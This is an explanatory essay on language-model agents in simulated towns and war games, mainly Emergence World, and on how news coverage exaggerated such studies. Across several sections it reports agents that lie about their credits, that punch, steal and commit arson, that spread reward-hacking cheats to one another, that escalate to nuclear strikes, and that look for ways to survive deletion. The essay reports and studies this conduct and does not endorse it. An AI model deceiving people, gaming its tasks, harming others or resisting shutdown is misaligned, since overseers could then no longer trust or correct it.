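A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with memory and tools, so that it can act over time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that puts together its prompts, runs its tools and keeps track of what has happened. Developers first train the model to continue human writing, then to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse some requests. This training is much longer than a Gathering agent's 40 million steps of one game, and nearly all of it takes place outside the game the agent will play.

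In the simulated towns and war games that researchers have built for language-model agents, no reward changes the model during play. An agent may have an energy level or a bank balance, but these are only lines of text in its prompt. In Gathering, by contrast, the reward trained the network but never appeared in its input. A language-model agent's behavior can still change over the days because the harness saves its memories and puts them into later prompts.

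Explaining violence in such a town therefore requires examining the model's earlier training, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before anything else), its tools, and the other agents' actions.

### Five towns with the same rules

The best-known of these experiments is *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from the company Emergence AI. It put ten agents, with the same characters and starting conditions, into each of five simulated towns for 15 days. Each town had more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall. The agents had more than 120 tools, which let them walk, talk, pay each other, publish blog posts and vote on laws, but also punch, steal and set fire to buildings. In four towns a single model ran every character, with a different model in each town. In the fifth, the researchers divided the characters among the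 four models.

An agent dies when its energy runs out or when the town votes to remove it. Energy falls constantly, and recharging costs ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with 3 credits and can earn more by describing its recent achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. It can also ask for a gift or steal up to 10 credits at once. Agents have no tool for killing each other directly.

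The crime totals below come from the company's blog post, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, and the other figures from the paper.

| Model running the town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Verified false pleas of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 3 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |

Grok's total was much lower than Gemini's only because all the Grok agents were dead after about four days. Until then they committed about 46 crimes a day, the same rate that the Gemini agents kept up for 15 days. *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*, in the Bosnian newspaper Avaz, lists 106 assaults, 71 thefts and 6 arsons by the Grok agents, or 183 crimes in all, but Moneywise gives a total of 204 for the same town.

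The violence began within hours of the start. Blackbox, an intelligence specialist, punched Anchor, a conflict mediator, and Anchor punched back. About an hour later Flora, a resource manager, threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. Akkil and colleagues report that similar chains of retaliation continued for the rest of the run.

Violence and collapse did not reliably occur together in these towns. The Gemini agents committed hundreds of crimes and all survived. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes, but all died within seven days because they did not do what they needed to do to survive. The Grok agents also all died, but that does not establish that violence killed them. Theft may well have hastened some of their deaths, since agents need credits to recharge.

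The Claude town had no crimes, and its legislature cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and approved nearly all of them. It also had the most verified lies. For example, an agent would say that it had no credits left and would shut down unless somebody sent one, when the town's ledger showed that it still had credits. The researchers identified the lies by having another language model flag suspicious actions and then checking the flags against the ledger.

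Those 18 lies come from fewer separate events, because a plea to five neighbours counts five times. The Claude town's 29 flags, which include 11 from openly declared experiments in spreading false claims, come from about six episodes. The Claude agents also had more time, and 18 lies in 15 days is nearly the same daily rate as the Grok town's four false pleas in four days. Gemini's count of 3 may be too low, because the model that did the flagging also belongs to the Gemini family.

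### Two totals for the mixed town

The blog post reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, while the paper reports 237, and neither explains the difference. They probably describe the same set of runs, because their voting figures for the Claude town are identical.

The paper's total is the sum of 158 violent acts, 24 thefts and 55 arsons. The researchers say it covers punches, thefts and arson, but it seems to include at least one threat, because the one violent act attributed to an agent called Kade is logged as intimidation. Emergence AI lists intimidation as part of its crime measure on the GitHub page for *Emergence World*, so the blog might have counted threats that the paper left out, though Kade's case is evidence against this explanation.

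Arson is another possible source. The paper's breakdown gives Flora 28 arsons, but its account of Flora's campaign gives 56. Adding the missing 28 would raise 237 only to 265. Failed attempts could make up some of the remainder, since the researchers say they counted only crimes that succeeded. A much looser count, in which the flagging model also counted attempts and mere mentions of crimes, reached 600 for the same town.

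The mixed town's crime total is uncertain by about a third until the company publishes its counting rule, but it is clearer who committed most of the crimes. Flora and Mira, two characters that Gemini ran, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's count.

### What the agents read before they acted

Akkil and colleagues published their prompts, which forbid violence. Agents read that physical violence is criminal and that theft is illegal and risky, and the descriptions of the punching, stealing and arson tools label each as a crime.

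The same prompts give agents reasons to use these tools. Each agent has a need called Influence, measured from 0 to 100. It can restore Influence by getting a law passed or writing a good blog post, or it can "assert social dominance through physical interactions (punch, intimidate, kiss, flirt, hug)". The warning that violence is criminal comes immediately after this line. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers reprint the line without the list in brackets but also describe that version as verbatim.

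Agents read that they "WILL DIE" if their energy reaches 0%. A section headed "BIAS TOWARD ACTION" warns them that talk and passive observation drain energy and influence faster. They also read that their ultimate goal is to live, explore and thrive, and that they should not simply follow others.

Some characters got more specific encouragement. The researchers call Anchor a conflict mediator, but its instructions are to "manufacture productive conflict" by several means, including "physical confrontations". Blackbox's instructions include "Take what you can", and Flora's include using resources to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals".

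The arson tool has the strangest description, which calls arson an extreme criminal act and tells agents to "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Stealing can pay for energy and punching can restore Influence, but the published description of arson mentions neither benefit. The only reason it gives for using the tool is the agent's character. The researchers say they included the criminal tools to create genuine moral dilemmas, and a tool that agents had no reason to use would not have created one.

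The published rules also prohibit less than the company says they do. Its blog post mentions explicit prohibitions on theft, violence, arson, deception and resource hoarding. The town's starting constitution has five articles, on amendments, civic participation, contribution, identity and the credit economy, and none bans any of these acts. The prompts and tool descriptions do ban theft, violence and arson. The published text doesn't ban deception or hoarding, so the Claude agents who lied about their credits broke no rule in it.

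### Models and instructions as causes

Agents with nearly the same instructions behaved very differently from town to town, so the choice of model matters a great deal. The instructions differed in the line that told each agent which model powered its "brain". Grok's reputation may therefore have influenced how the Grok agents behaved, but this one line is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 683 crimes and none.

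The comparison shows differences between models, but because they all received the same instructions, it cannot show what they would have done without the encouragement. Akkil and colleagues write that a high crime count under identical rules points to the model "rather than to environmental conditions". That doesn't follow. Suppose that the Gemini agents would have committed 20 crimes instead of 683 if the instructions had not listed punching as a source of Influence or described arson as an outlet for revenge, and that the Claude agents would have committed none either way. The published table would be the same, even though the wording had caused nearly all the crime in the Gemini town.

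The instructions alone were not enough to produce violence. The Claude and GPT-5-mini agents received them and committed almost no crimes. In the mixed town, Gemini ran Anchor, the character explicitly instructed to use physical confrontations, and Anchor committed only three crimes. The evidence shows at most that some models, given these instructions and tools, were often violent.

The researchers could separate the causes with further runs that each change one thing, such as removing punching from the list of ways to restore Influence, describing arson only by its effects, or making energy last indefinitely. The paper reports no such runs. Live Science quotes Belinda Chiera, an AI researcher at Adelaide University, on the general point that open-ended environments make it harder to isolate causes and compare runs cleanly.

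Akkil and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their limitations section. They ran each configuration several times and found that each town's general character was consistent across runs, though the exact numbers varied. Their figures come from one representative run per town. They make no statistical claims about which model is better, and they ask readers to treat their observations as illustrations, not causal claims. They chose small, cheap versions of each company's models because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive. Those models were well behind the best available by the end of 2026.

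In September 2026 the company released a sequel, Emergence World 2, with seven towns and a 16-day trial. Barkley (2026) reports in the Bloomberg article *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that the researchers introduced shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. Agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When they believed humans might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

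The sequel is weak evidence about what caused the violence in the original towns. The company had planned to use newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it also added the shocks, so either change could explain a difference between the experiments. Barkley gives no crime counts for the individual towns.

### Survival pressure in other simulations

Smaller simulations have isolated some of these factors. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language-model agents in a setting modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather sugar on a grid. The agents used up energy and died when it ran out. They could gather food, share it, reproduce or attack. No one instructed them to stay alive at others' expense. When food was plentiful, they shared and reproduced. Under extreme scarcity, agents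 running on the strongest models attacked in more than 80 per cent of cases.

This resembles the result in Gathering, except that Gathering's agents learned to fire over thousands of episodes in which they were rewarded for collecting apples, while the language models already had the response when the simulation began. In a second test, Masumori and Ikegami instructed agents to fetch treasure from beyond a zone of lethal poison. Compliance fell from 100 per cent without the poison to 33 per cent with it.

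Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on large amounts of text gives models survival-oriented habits. A sceptic could reply that human writing is full of starving characters who fight over food, and that a model which recognises the situation will continue it in the usual way. Both explanations trace the behaviour to the training text, but a researcher could test between them by keeping the simulation's numbers and changing its words. If "energy" becomes "points" and "die" becomes "stop", an agent with a general tendency to keep its energy above zero should behave the same, while an agent that is continuing a familiar story may not.

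Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, did change the words, although they chose the agents' goal. Five small open models, each running one agent, lived through 30 simulated days. Every word they generated cost energy. They earned energy by answering exam questions, worth 200 for an easy one and 800 for a hard one, and they shut down at zero unless another agent donated some. The cost of a call to the model was

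C = 0.015 × T × √S

where T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the agent generated and S is the model's size in billions of adjustable numbers. A thousand tokens therefore cost 30 for a model of size 4 and 45 for a model of size 9, so thinking hard about an easy question could eat up much of the reward.

All the agents were told that their main motivation was to survive. In the competitive version they were also told that their goal was to maximise their own energy, and in the cooperative version, the total energy of all agents. With the cooperative wording, agents started donating to revive others, and sometimes shut themselves down as a result. So one sentence in the prompt was enough, at least sometimes, to override the instruction to survive.

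In another variant, Hansen and colleagues gave the agents an easy way to sabotage each other, but the agents rarely used it. Agents in the competitive version were self-serving in less direct ways, such as in the advice they gave each other about which jobs to take. Survival pressure and a destructive option were not enough to produce much open aggression here. However, these models were much smaller than Gemini 3 Flash, and nothing in the description of the experiment suggests that sabotage brought the social benefits that punching did in Emergence World.

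In war games, agents face conflict without the threat of starvation. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had a single language model run all eight fictional nations in each 14-turn game. Each turn, the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from sending messages to launching nuclear weapons. The researchers tested five models in scenarios that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

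All five models escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms against each other and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The most extreme behaviour came from GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to be a helpful and harmless assistant. It justified one nuclear strike by writing "We have it! Let's use it." The ordinary version of GPT-4 was much more restrained, which suggests that this training can strongly affect aggression even when the game stays the same. All five models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would act.

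As in Emergence World, the designers included violence as an option, which a game about military decisions can hardly leave out. The more informative result is how often different models chose it over the peaceful options.

### The influence of other agents

In the all-Claude town, Kade, a risk researcher, committed no crimes in 1,826 actions. Claude also ran Kade in the mixed town, where Flora was burning down buildings. Arson closes a building for four hours, and agents can recharge only at home, so an agent whose home is burned can't recharge until it reopens. By the tenth day Flora had burned Kade's home and the library twice each. Kade threatened Flora in a message that began "You burned my home twice", and then stole from Flora twice.

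Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct shifts towards the norms of the agents around it. They conclude that safety is a property of the population as well as the model. The company's blog goes further and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

Retaliation is a simpler explanation for Kade's behaviour, since all three of its crimes were against the agent that had burned its home. If Kade had absorbed a norm that crime was acceptable, it might have robbed somebody who had done it no harm. Kade may have been just as ready to retaliate in the Claude town, but nobody burned its home there. Unlike a Gathering agent, Kade had the information it needed to hold a grudge, because the harness records past events and tense relationships and puts both into the prompt.

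The number of crimes is also very small. Kade committed its three crimes in 4,122 actions. At that rate, an agent would commit an average of about 1.3 crimes in 1,826 actions, and if crimes occurred independently, it would commit none about a quarter of the time. But Kade's three crimes were all part of one quarrel, which makes it even less surprising that Kade committed none in the Claude town. Lovely, the other Claude agent in the mixed town, committed no crimes.

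The Grok agents changed more, and in the opposite direction. Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbours restrained them. That is possible, but Grok ran only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox in the mixed town. Gemini ran Anchor and Flora, who had taken part in the first day's fighting in the Grok town. A fair comparison would look at only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox in both towns, but the paper does not give those figures. The Grok agents may also have had fewer neighbours who hit back, and so fewer chances to get into the long exchanges of blows that filled their own town.

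Controlled experiments give much better evidence that agents influence each other. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94 per cent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

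Unlike Kade, these agents had no injury to avenge. They also cheated on new tasks, which fits the word "norm" better than a reprisal against one arsonist does. Seeing the teammate's cheat rejected rather than accepted made little difference. A rejection should have deterred agents that copied the cheat only because it succeeded, so the example itself probably accounts for much of the effect. Cheating on a task is very different from arson, and Vaid's result does not show that violence spreads in the same way. But it makes Akkil and colleagues' general claim about populations more plausible than their own evidence does.

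### The model's want or the character's

When Flora, a character played by Gemini, burns a building, it is unclear whether the desire behind it, if there is one, is Gemini's or Flora's. This question doesn't arise in the game Gathering, because the network there isn't playing a character.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a model is best understood as playing a character. In a game of twenty questions, a human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A language model can answer every question without having settled on an object, and if the user has it generate the final answer again, it may name a different one that fits the earlier answers just as well. Those earlier answers came from a range of possible characters rather than from one with a particular object in mind. On this view, it makes sense to talk about what the character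 wants, but it is a mistake to attribute the same desire to the model.

The view fits Emergence World, where the instructions explicitly tell agents what to do if "your character" longs for revenge. It also fits the differences between characters played by the same model. Gemini ran Flora, Mira and Anchor in the mixed town, but crimes made up 7.8 per cent of Flora's actions, 3.1 per cent of Mira's and 0.6 per cent of Anchor's. If the desire to do harm belonged to Gemini alone, the thirteenfold gap between Flora and Anchor would need some further explanation.

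But the model playing a character also matters. Kade had a crime rate of 3.6 per cent when Grok played it in the Grok town, against 0.07 per cent when Claude played it in the mixed town. In the Claude town, none of the ten characters physically attacked anyone, not even an Anchor with instructions to use physical confrontations. A defender of the role-play view can answer that Claude is itself a character, a helpful assistant that the company's training has made very hard to displace. That may be right, but it would mean that some characters last across thousands of conversations and many different prompts, and such a character begins to look like something that could have wants of its own.

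In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that having beliefs and desires requires internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. They think language models meet the first requirement. They argue that several philosophical theories of representation support this conclusion, and researchers have found structures inside the models that track features of the world. They find the evidence on dispositions to act inconclusive.

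Emergence World offers only partial evidence on the second requirement. Gemini's agents kept committing crimes for 15 days, and at similar rates in two different populations, 5.3 per cent of actions in their own town and 4.2 per cent in the mixed one. That is some sign of a stable disposition, but a robust one should also survive a change of instructions, and every Gemini agent read the same account of Influence and arson. If rewording two sentences would have stopped the fires, the disposition depended on that prompt as well as on Gemini. The missing runs would therefore bear on both the philosophical question and the practical one.

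In the company's strangest case, the agent Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal after the mixed town's government and its own relationships broke down. In its diary, it called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". An agent that wanted above all to keep running would not have voted that way, whatever its prompt said about dying, but a model writing the end of a tragic character's story might well have.

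Shanahan and colleagues warn against taking comfort from this. A model that only plays a character bent on survival can do as much damage as one that really wants to survive, if it has the tools to act as that character would. Flora's fires closed the library to everyone in town, and would have done so even if neither the model nor the character had wanted anything.

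## How these experiments become alarming news

In May 2026 the Guardian called Flora and Mira an "AI Bonnie and Clyde". Coverage of DeepMind's apple gatherers was similar in February 2017, when several outlets reported that Google's AI had become "highly aggressive". Most of the figures and quotations in these stories are accurate. The alarm comes mainly from a few added claims and from parts of the set-up that the stories leave out.

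### The 2017 stories against the paper

Leibo and colleagues used the phrase "highly aggressive" in their paper for policies that fired the beam often. Quartz, in *Google's AI got "highly aggressive" when competition got stressful*, and HuffPost UK put the phrase in quotation marks but didn't explain that it referred to a count of shots, so a reader who knows only the everyday meaning will imagine hostility.

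Wired's headline gave the AI a motive, saying that it became aggressive when it felt like it was going to lose. ScienceAlert's *Google Deep Mind has learned to become highly aggressive in stressful situations* made the same claim, and IBTimes UK wrote in *Google's DeepMind tests AI vs AI* that the AI may turn aggressive "if it feels it may lose out". Nothing in the experiment matches this motive. The agents had no access to the score and no memory of how the game had gone. They also had no way to lose, because an agent earned a point for each apple regardless of what its rival collected, and got no bonus for finishing ahead. Leibo and colleagues didn't compare agents that were ahead with agents that were behind, so they could not have found that losing made a difference. The "stress" in two of these headlines seems to mean that apples were scarce.

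DeepMind is a company, but ScienceAlert also treated it as a single machine that had beaten the world's best Go players, learned to mimic a human voice and then started attacking its opponents. Separate systems did these things, and each Gathering agent was a new, very small network that learned one game.

Quartz reported that the agents played 40 million rounds of the game. They trained for 40 million steps, or 40,000 rounds, so the figure is a thousand times too high, though the error makes little difference to the story. ScienceAlert's "40 million turns" is correct if a turn means one step.

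Hitting the other agent earned no reward, as ScienceAlert correctly reported, so firing could help an agent only through apples it collected later. Even that benefit tended to disappear when both agents were aggressive. In every setting that qualified as a social dilemma, two aggressive agents each earned less than two peaceful ones. HuffPost UK nonetheless told readers that "the aggression was rewarded", reasoning that the two agents would otherwise have ended up with equal numbers of apples. Its headline also described the AI as attacking "To Get What It Wants", and Big Think used the words "what it wants" too.

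The claim that smarter AI is more aggressive did the most to make the result sound like a warning. Quartz put it in the second paragraph and left Wolfpack, where larger networks cooperated more, until further down. ScienceAlert wrongly wrote that aggression set in "only when" DeepMind tested more complex networks, since the main experiment had already produced highly aggressive agents with the small standard network. ScienceAlert had taken part of its account from Gizmodo. OODA Loop's *Google's new AI has learned to become "highly aggressive" in stressful situations* (2017), a short digest, then reprinted ScienceAlert's passage without the description of Wolfpack, so its readers got only the half of the result about aggression.

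Morris (2017), in *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*, an article for Fortune, drew the most alarming conclusion, that smart robots have "no inherent hesitation to harm one another", and presumably none about harming people who get in their way. Gathering could not have tested this, because a hit made the other player lose some time and nothing in the reward marked that as harm, so the agents had no reason to hesitate. But Morris also reported the Wolfpack result and questioned DeepMind's comparison of its agents to *homo economicus*, the purely self-interested person of economic theory. Morris pointed out that people are less consistent, and that designers could give robots rules that override their narrow goals.

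Other outlets got the main point right within a week. Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* (2017) had the subheading "Depending on the rules, AI will help or turn on each other". It described both games and explained that larger networks fired more because aiming is difficult. SiliconANGLE (2017) quoted DeepMind's statement that a greater capacity for complex strategies may produce either more or less cooperation. Defence in Depth's *Opening salvo fired in coming war with machines* (2017) has a joking title, but its first point about the agents is that they did not fight or cooperate for the reasons people do.

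A story could also open with alarm and then describe the research carefully. Jeremy Kahn's report for Bloomberg, which New Equipment Digest reprinted, opens with the question of whether our robot overlords will kill us. It then gives both results and their likely explanation, along with Leibo's remark that the agents could not infer each other's intent. Someone who read only the headline, *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate*, would have missed these details.

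Corrections came more slowly. ScienceAlert republished its story some time after 2017. In response to reports of an AI that attacks when it feels it is about to lose, IFLScience explained that the study was about how cooperation develops. But it also described the agents as trying to gather more apples than each other, which was not their task.

### How a technical term becomes a headline

The claim about intelligence began with the researchers' comparison between two sizes of network. In the paper, Leibo and colleagues wrote that the number of hidden units "may be interpreted as their cognitive capacity". In DeepMind's announcement, they referred to "the agents' cognitive capacity" without the "may be". Quartz then wrote of a "more intelligent" network, and Morris of "smart robots". Together, these small changes turned a count of units in a tiny network into a statement about intelligence.

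The word "greed" had a similar history. In the paper it is only the name of the inequality T > R. HuffPost UK and ScienceAlert both printed a sentence from the paper about the "greed motivation" so that it looks like part of Leibo's interview with Wired. Without the inequality, the sentence reads as a scientist's observation that the machines were greedy.

Computer scientists have complained about this habit for half a century. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, objected to giving parts of a program names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who uses one assumes what needs to be shown, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". The blog post *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reprints McDermott's remedy, which was to call the program's main loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it understands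 something.

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, connected news headlines to how researchers name their tests. They name a test after the skill they hope it measures, such as reading comprehension. When a program outscores people on the test, the result is a headline like "Computers are getting better than humans at reading".

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) called this problem "suggestive definitions". A researcher gives a technical term a name with an everyday meaning, such as "curiosity" or "fear", and the name brings in associations that nobody has argued for. Later researchers have to choose between repeating the misleading term and confusing readers with a new one. Careful wording in one paper may not help much. Lipton and Steinhardt mention a paper that properly limited its claim of human-level performance to one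 image-sorting task, but popular articles still described image classifiers as surpassing human abilities in general.

McDermott's remedy is easy to try on Gathering because the paper already has a neutral name for its measure, the beam-use rate. The main finding would then be that programs had a higher beam-use rate if they learned the game while green squares grew back slowly. That wording wouldn't alarm anyone, but it would also hide the purpose of the study. The researchers built the game as a model of conflict over scarce resources, and readers can tell from "aggressive" what the shots are meant to represent. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that such words can be useful if the researcher qualifies them. Here the researchers did so by defining "aggressive" in the paper, but the headlines left the definition out.

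### Measuring human-like language and its effects

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, found a way to measure how far a sentence treats a piece of technology as a person. They hide the word for the technology and have a language model estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. The score is

A = ln(P_human / P_non-human)

where P_human is the total probability of words like "he" and "she", and P_non-human that of words like "it". If the model gives 0.3 to the human pronouns and 0.1 to the others, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. A score of 0 means that both kinds are equally likely.

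Cheng and colleagues applied this measure to the abstracts of about 600,000 computer science and statistics papers posted between 2007 and 2023, and to nearly 14,000 news headlines about such papers. Humanizing language became more common in the abstracts over time, and was most common in papers about language models. The headlines scored higher than the abstracts, even when the researchers looked only at papers that had made the news, so journalists' choice of papers doesn't explain the gap. The headlines' scores did not rise significantly over the years.

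To find mentions of technology, Cheng and colleagues searched for words such as "model", "system" and "algorithm", but not "agent". Their measure would therefore usually miss a sentence about agents that learn aggressive policies, as in Gathering. This may partly explain why papers on multi-agent systems had some of the lowest scores of any field.

*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) used a simpler version of the score and counted abstracts with at least one sentence that leaned towards the human pronouns. Among abstracts that mention large language models, the share with such a sentence rose from just over 40 per cent in January 2023 to 48 per cent in December 2024.

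Critics of such language usually assume that it changes what readers believe. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 815 people in the United States in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Most participants read explanatory articles about language models or recommendation systems, written in either human-like or plain language. For example, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version, or "the mechanisms behind them" in the plain version. Another group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Before and after reading, everyone answered questions on subjects such as who is responsible for harm and whether people might lose control of AI.

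Human-like wording made almost no difference. The evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The articles about catastrophe, however, led readers to view AI's impact on society less favourably and to lose confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, were about 147,000 to 1 for the first change and 37 to 1 for the second. Hou and colleagues found no clear change in how much these readers feared losing control of AI.

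The experiment covered only one reading session, and Hou and colleagues warn that small effects might build up over years of exposure. Its human-like wording was also mild compared with the headlines of 2017. "How they think" loosely describes a mechanism, whereas "when it feels like it's going to lose" misstates when the agents fired. If content affects readers more than style does, an editor would do better to remove the false statement than to look for human-sounding verbs.

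### The coverage of Emergence World

The path from experiment to alarming news was shorter in 2026 because the company wrote dramatically from the start. In its blog post, Akkil and colleagues called Mira's vote for its own removal a "milestone for multi-agent research" and described agents testing the limits of their world. They also wrote that they were not making causal claims about the models and that the figures came from one representative run. They mentioned that arson was one of the tools once in the main text and once in a technical appendix, where "commit arson" ends a list that begins with talking and hugging.

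The Guardian's headline was about a digital arson spree. Cortright (2026), in *AI agents inevitably commit crimes in simulated worlds*, quotes the opening of the article, in which agents fall in "love", lose faith in their world, set fires and delete themselves. The "love" was a label in the software, which stores a description of each relationship. SAN, an American news site, reported that Mira and Flora had tagged each other as romantic partners. It also reported that other agents had drafted the proposal to remove the pair, and that Flora voted against it. Cortright's title adds the word "inevitably", although the agents in the Claude town committed no crimes.

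Readers could judge the arson better if they knew that the designers had supplied a tool for it and what the instructions said about it. The table shows what four longer reports included on these points.

| Report | Rules against crime | Arson supplied as a tool | Caution about single runs | Company's commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gizmodo | Only as a guess | No | No | Yes |
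| SAN | Yes | No | No | No |
| Live Science | Yes | Not clearly | Yes | No |

*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), published in Fortune, mentioned the 120 tools but gave only harmless examples, such as voting and planning. All the agents had the same tools, but Live Science wrote that programmers taught some models violence and theft while others picked them up. It also reported that agents "discovered" that violence could be used to influence others, although the prompt had told them that punching was a way to restore their Influence. None of the four reports mentions the line about punching or the description of arson as a tool for characters driven to revenge. Both are in the company's paper but not in its blog post, so a reporter who worked only from the post would not have seen them.

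Within a few sentences, SAN's report treats machine behaviour both as the agent's own choice and as a result of its programming. SAN wrote that Mira "decided that enough was enough", but that its farewell message was "likely a side effect of its programming". SAN also wrote that a well-behaved model which meets an aggressive one will eventually unlearn its guardrails. The evidence for this was mainly that Kade committed three crimes against the agent that had burned down Kade's home.

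Emergence ends its blog post by arguing that neural networks alone cannot reliably keep agents within limits, and that "formally verified safety architectures" must become a foundation of future systems. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Angelo quoted the recommendation without comment. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* pointed out that the company sells such a product and had not defined "crime".

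The experiment gives the recommendation little support, though a commercial interest doesn't make it wrong. No town had a formally verified safeguard, so the experiment couldn't show whether one would have helped. The Claude agents went 15 days without a recorded crime under the same written rules as the other agents. The designers could have prevented every fire by leaving out the arson tool. A verified system might achieve much the same result by blocking arson in code, but somebody would still have to specify in advance which actions to block.

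The story then entered a public record of AI harms, the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An AI system writes the monitor's summaries. OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026) classed the fires as an "AI Incident" rather than a hazard, on the grounds that they had done "real realized harm" to virtual communities and property. OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026) credits both Claude and Gemini with maintaining order, though the Gemini town had 683 crimes, the most of any. Both entries carry a notice that they don't represent the organisation's official views, but someone who counts incidents in the monitor may never see it.

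### Facebook's negotiators and the Air Force's drone

*Deal or No Deal?*, a June 2017 paper by the Facebook researchers Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, described programs that learned to bargain over books, hats and balls. Their reward depended only on the value of the deals they made, so when two of them trained together, their messages drifted away from English. The researchers dealt with this by keeping one program fixed while the other trained. By the end of July, news outlets were running headlines that Facebook had shut down an AI that had invented its own language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, replied that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI.

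The other case involved no experiment. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said the drone killed its operator because the operator kept vetoing strikes. The society published an account of the talk, and news outlets around the world repeated it. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The story is a sensible illustration of a badly written reward, but the news reports were false, and a reporter could have found that out by asking whether the simulation had been run.

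### Dismissing too much

People who have recognized a few of these stories as misleading may start to dismiss all of them on the grounds that the machine only did what somebody told it to do. REINS responded to DeepMind's results with "I am surprised that they are surprised", reasoning that everything obviously depends on the game. Engadget made the same observation about the rules but treated it as the finding. REINS and Loukides took it as a reason to think there had been nothing to find, yet REINS got the direction of the results backwards.

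The reply that "the prompt encouraged it" can be true but incomplete. Emergence AI's instructions gave agents in every town reasons to punch and burn, yet the number of crimes ranged from none to 683. The prompt alone doesn't explain why some models acted on that encouragement and others did not. The same question arises outside games, since in 2026 several AI companies confirmed that their models had entered outside systems during tests.

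### What a careful report would include

Four facts would have prevented most of the errors above, and they fit in a short paragraph:

| | Gathering | Emergence World |
|---|---|---|
| Reward or prompt | 1 point for an apple and nothing for a hit | Instructions to survive, a ban on violence, and a line offering punches as a way to restore Influence |
| Available actions | Eight, including the beam | More than 120 tools, including punching, theft and arson |
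| Comparison | Separate agents that learned with scarce or plentiful apples | Different models under nearly the same instructions |
| Number of runs | Not given for each setting | Several for each town, with figures from one |

The comparison is the easiest of these to get wrong. The researchers found that agents that learned with few apples fired more than agents that learned with many. Saying so takes only a few more words than the inaccurate "agents turned aggressive as the apples ran out". In the published run of Emergence World, Gemini's agents committed more crimes than Claude's, but showing that Gemini is violent would also require runs with different instructions.

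The conclusions that a striking episode can support depend on how many times the experiment was run. Live Science quoted Adrian Kosowski, chief scientific officer of the AI company Pathway, on "the danger" of "overinterpreting single runs". He said that long tests of agents become science only when researchers can reproduce, disturb and explain the sudden changes they see. Mira's vote to delete itself happened once in the published run, and reporters can describe it accurately as long as they say it happened once.
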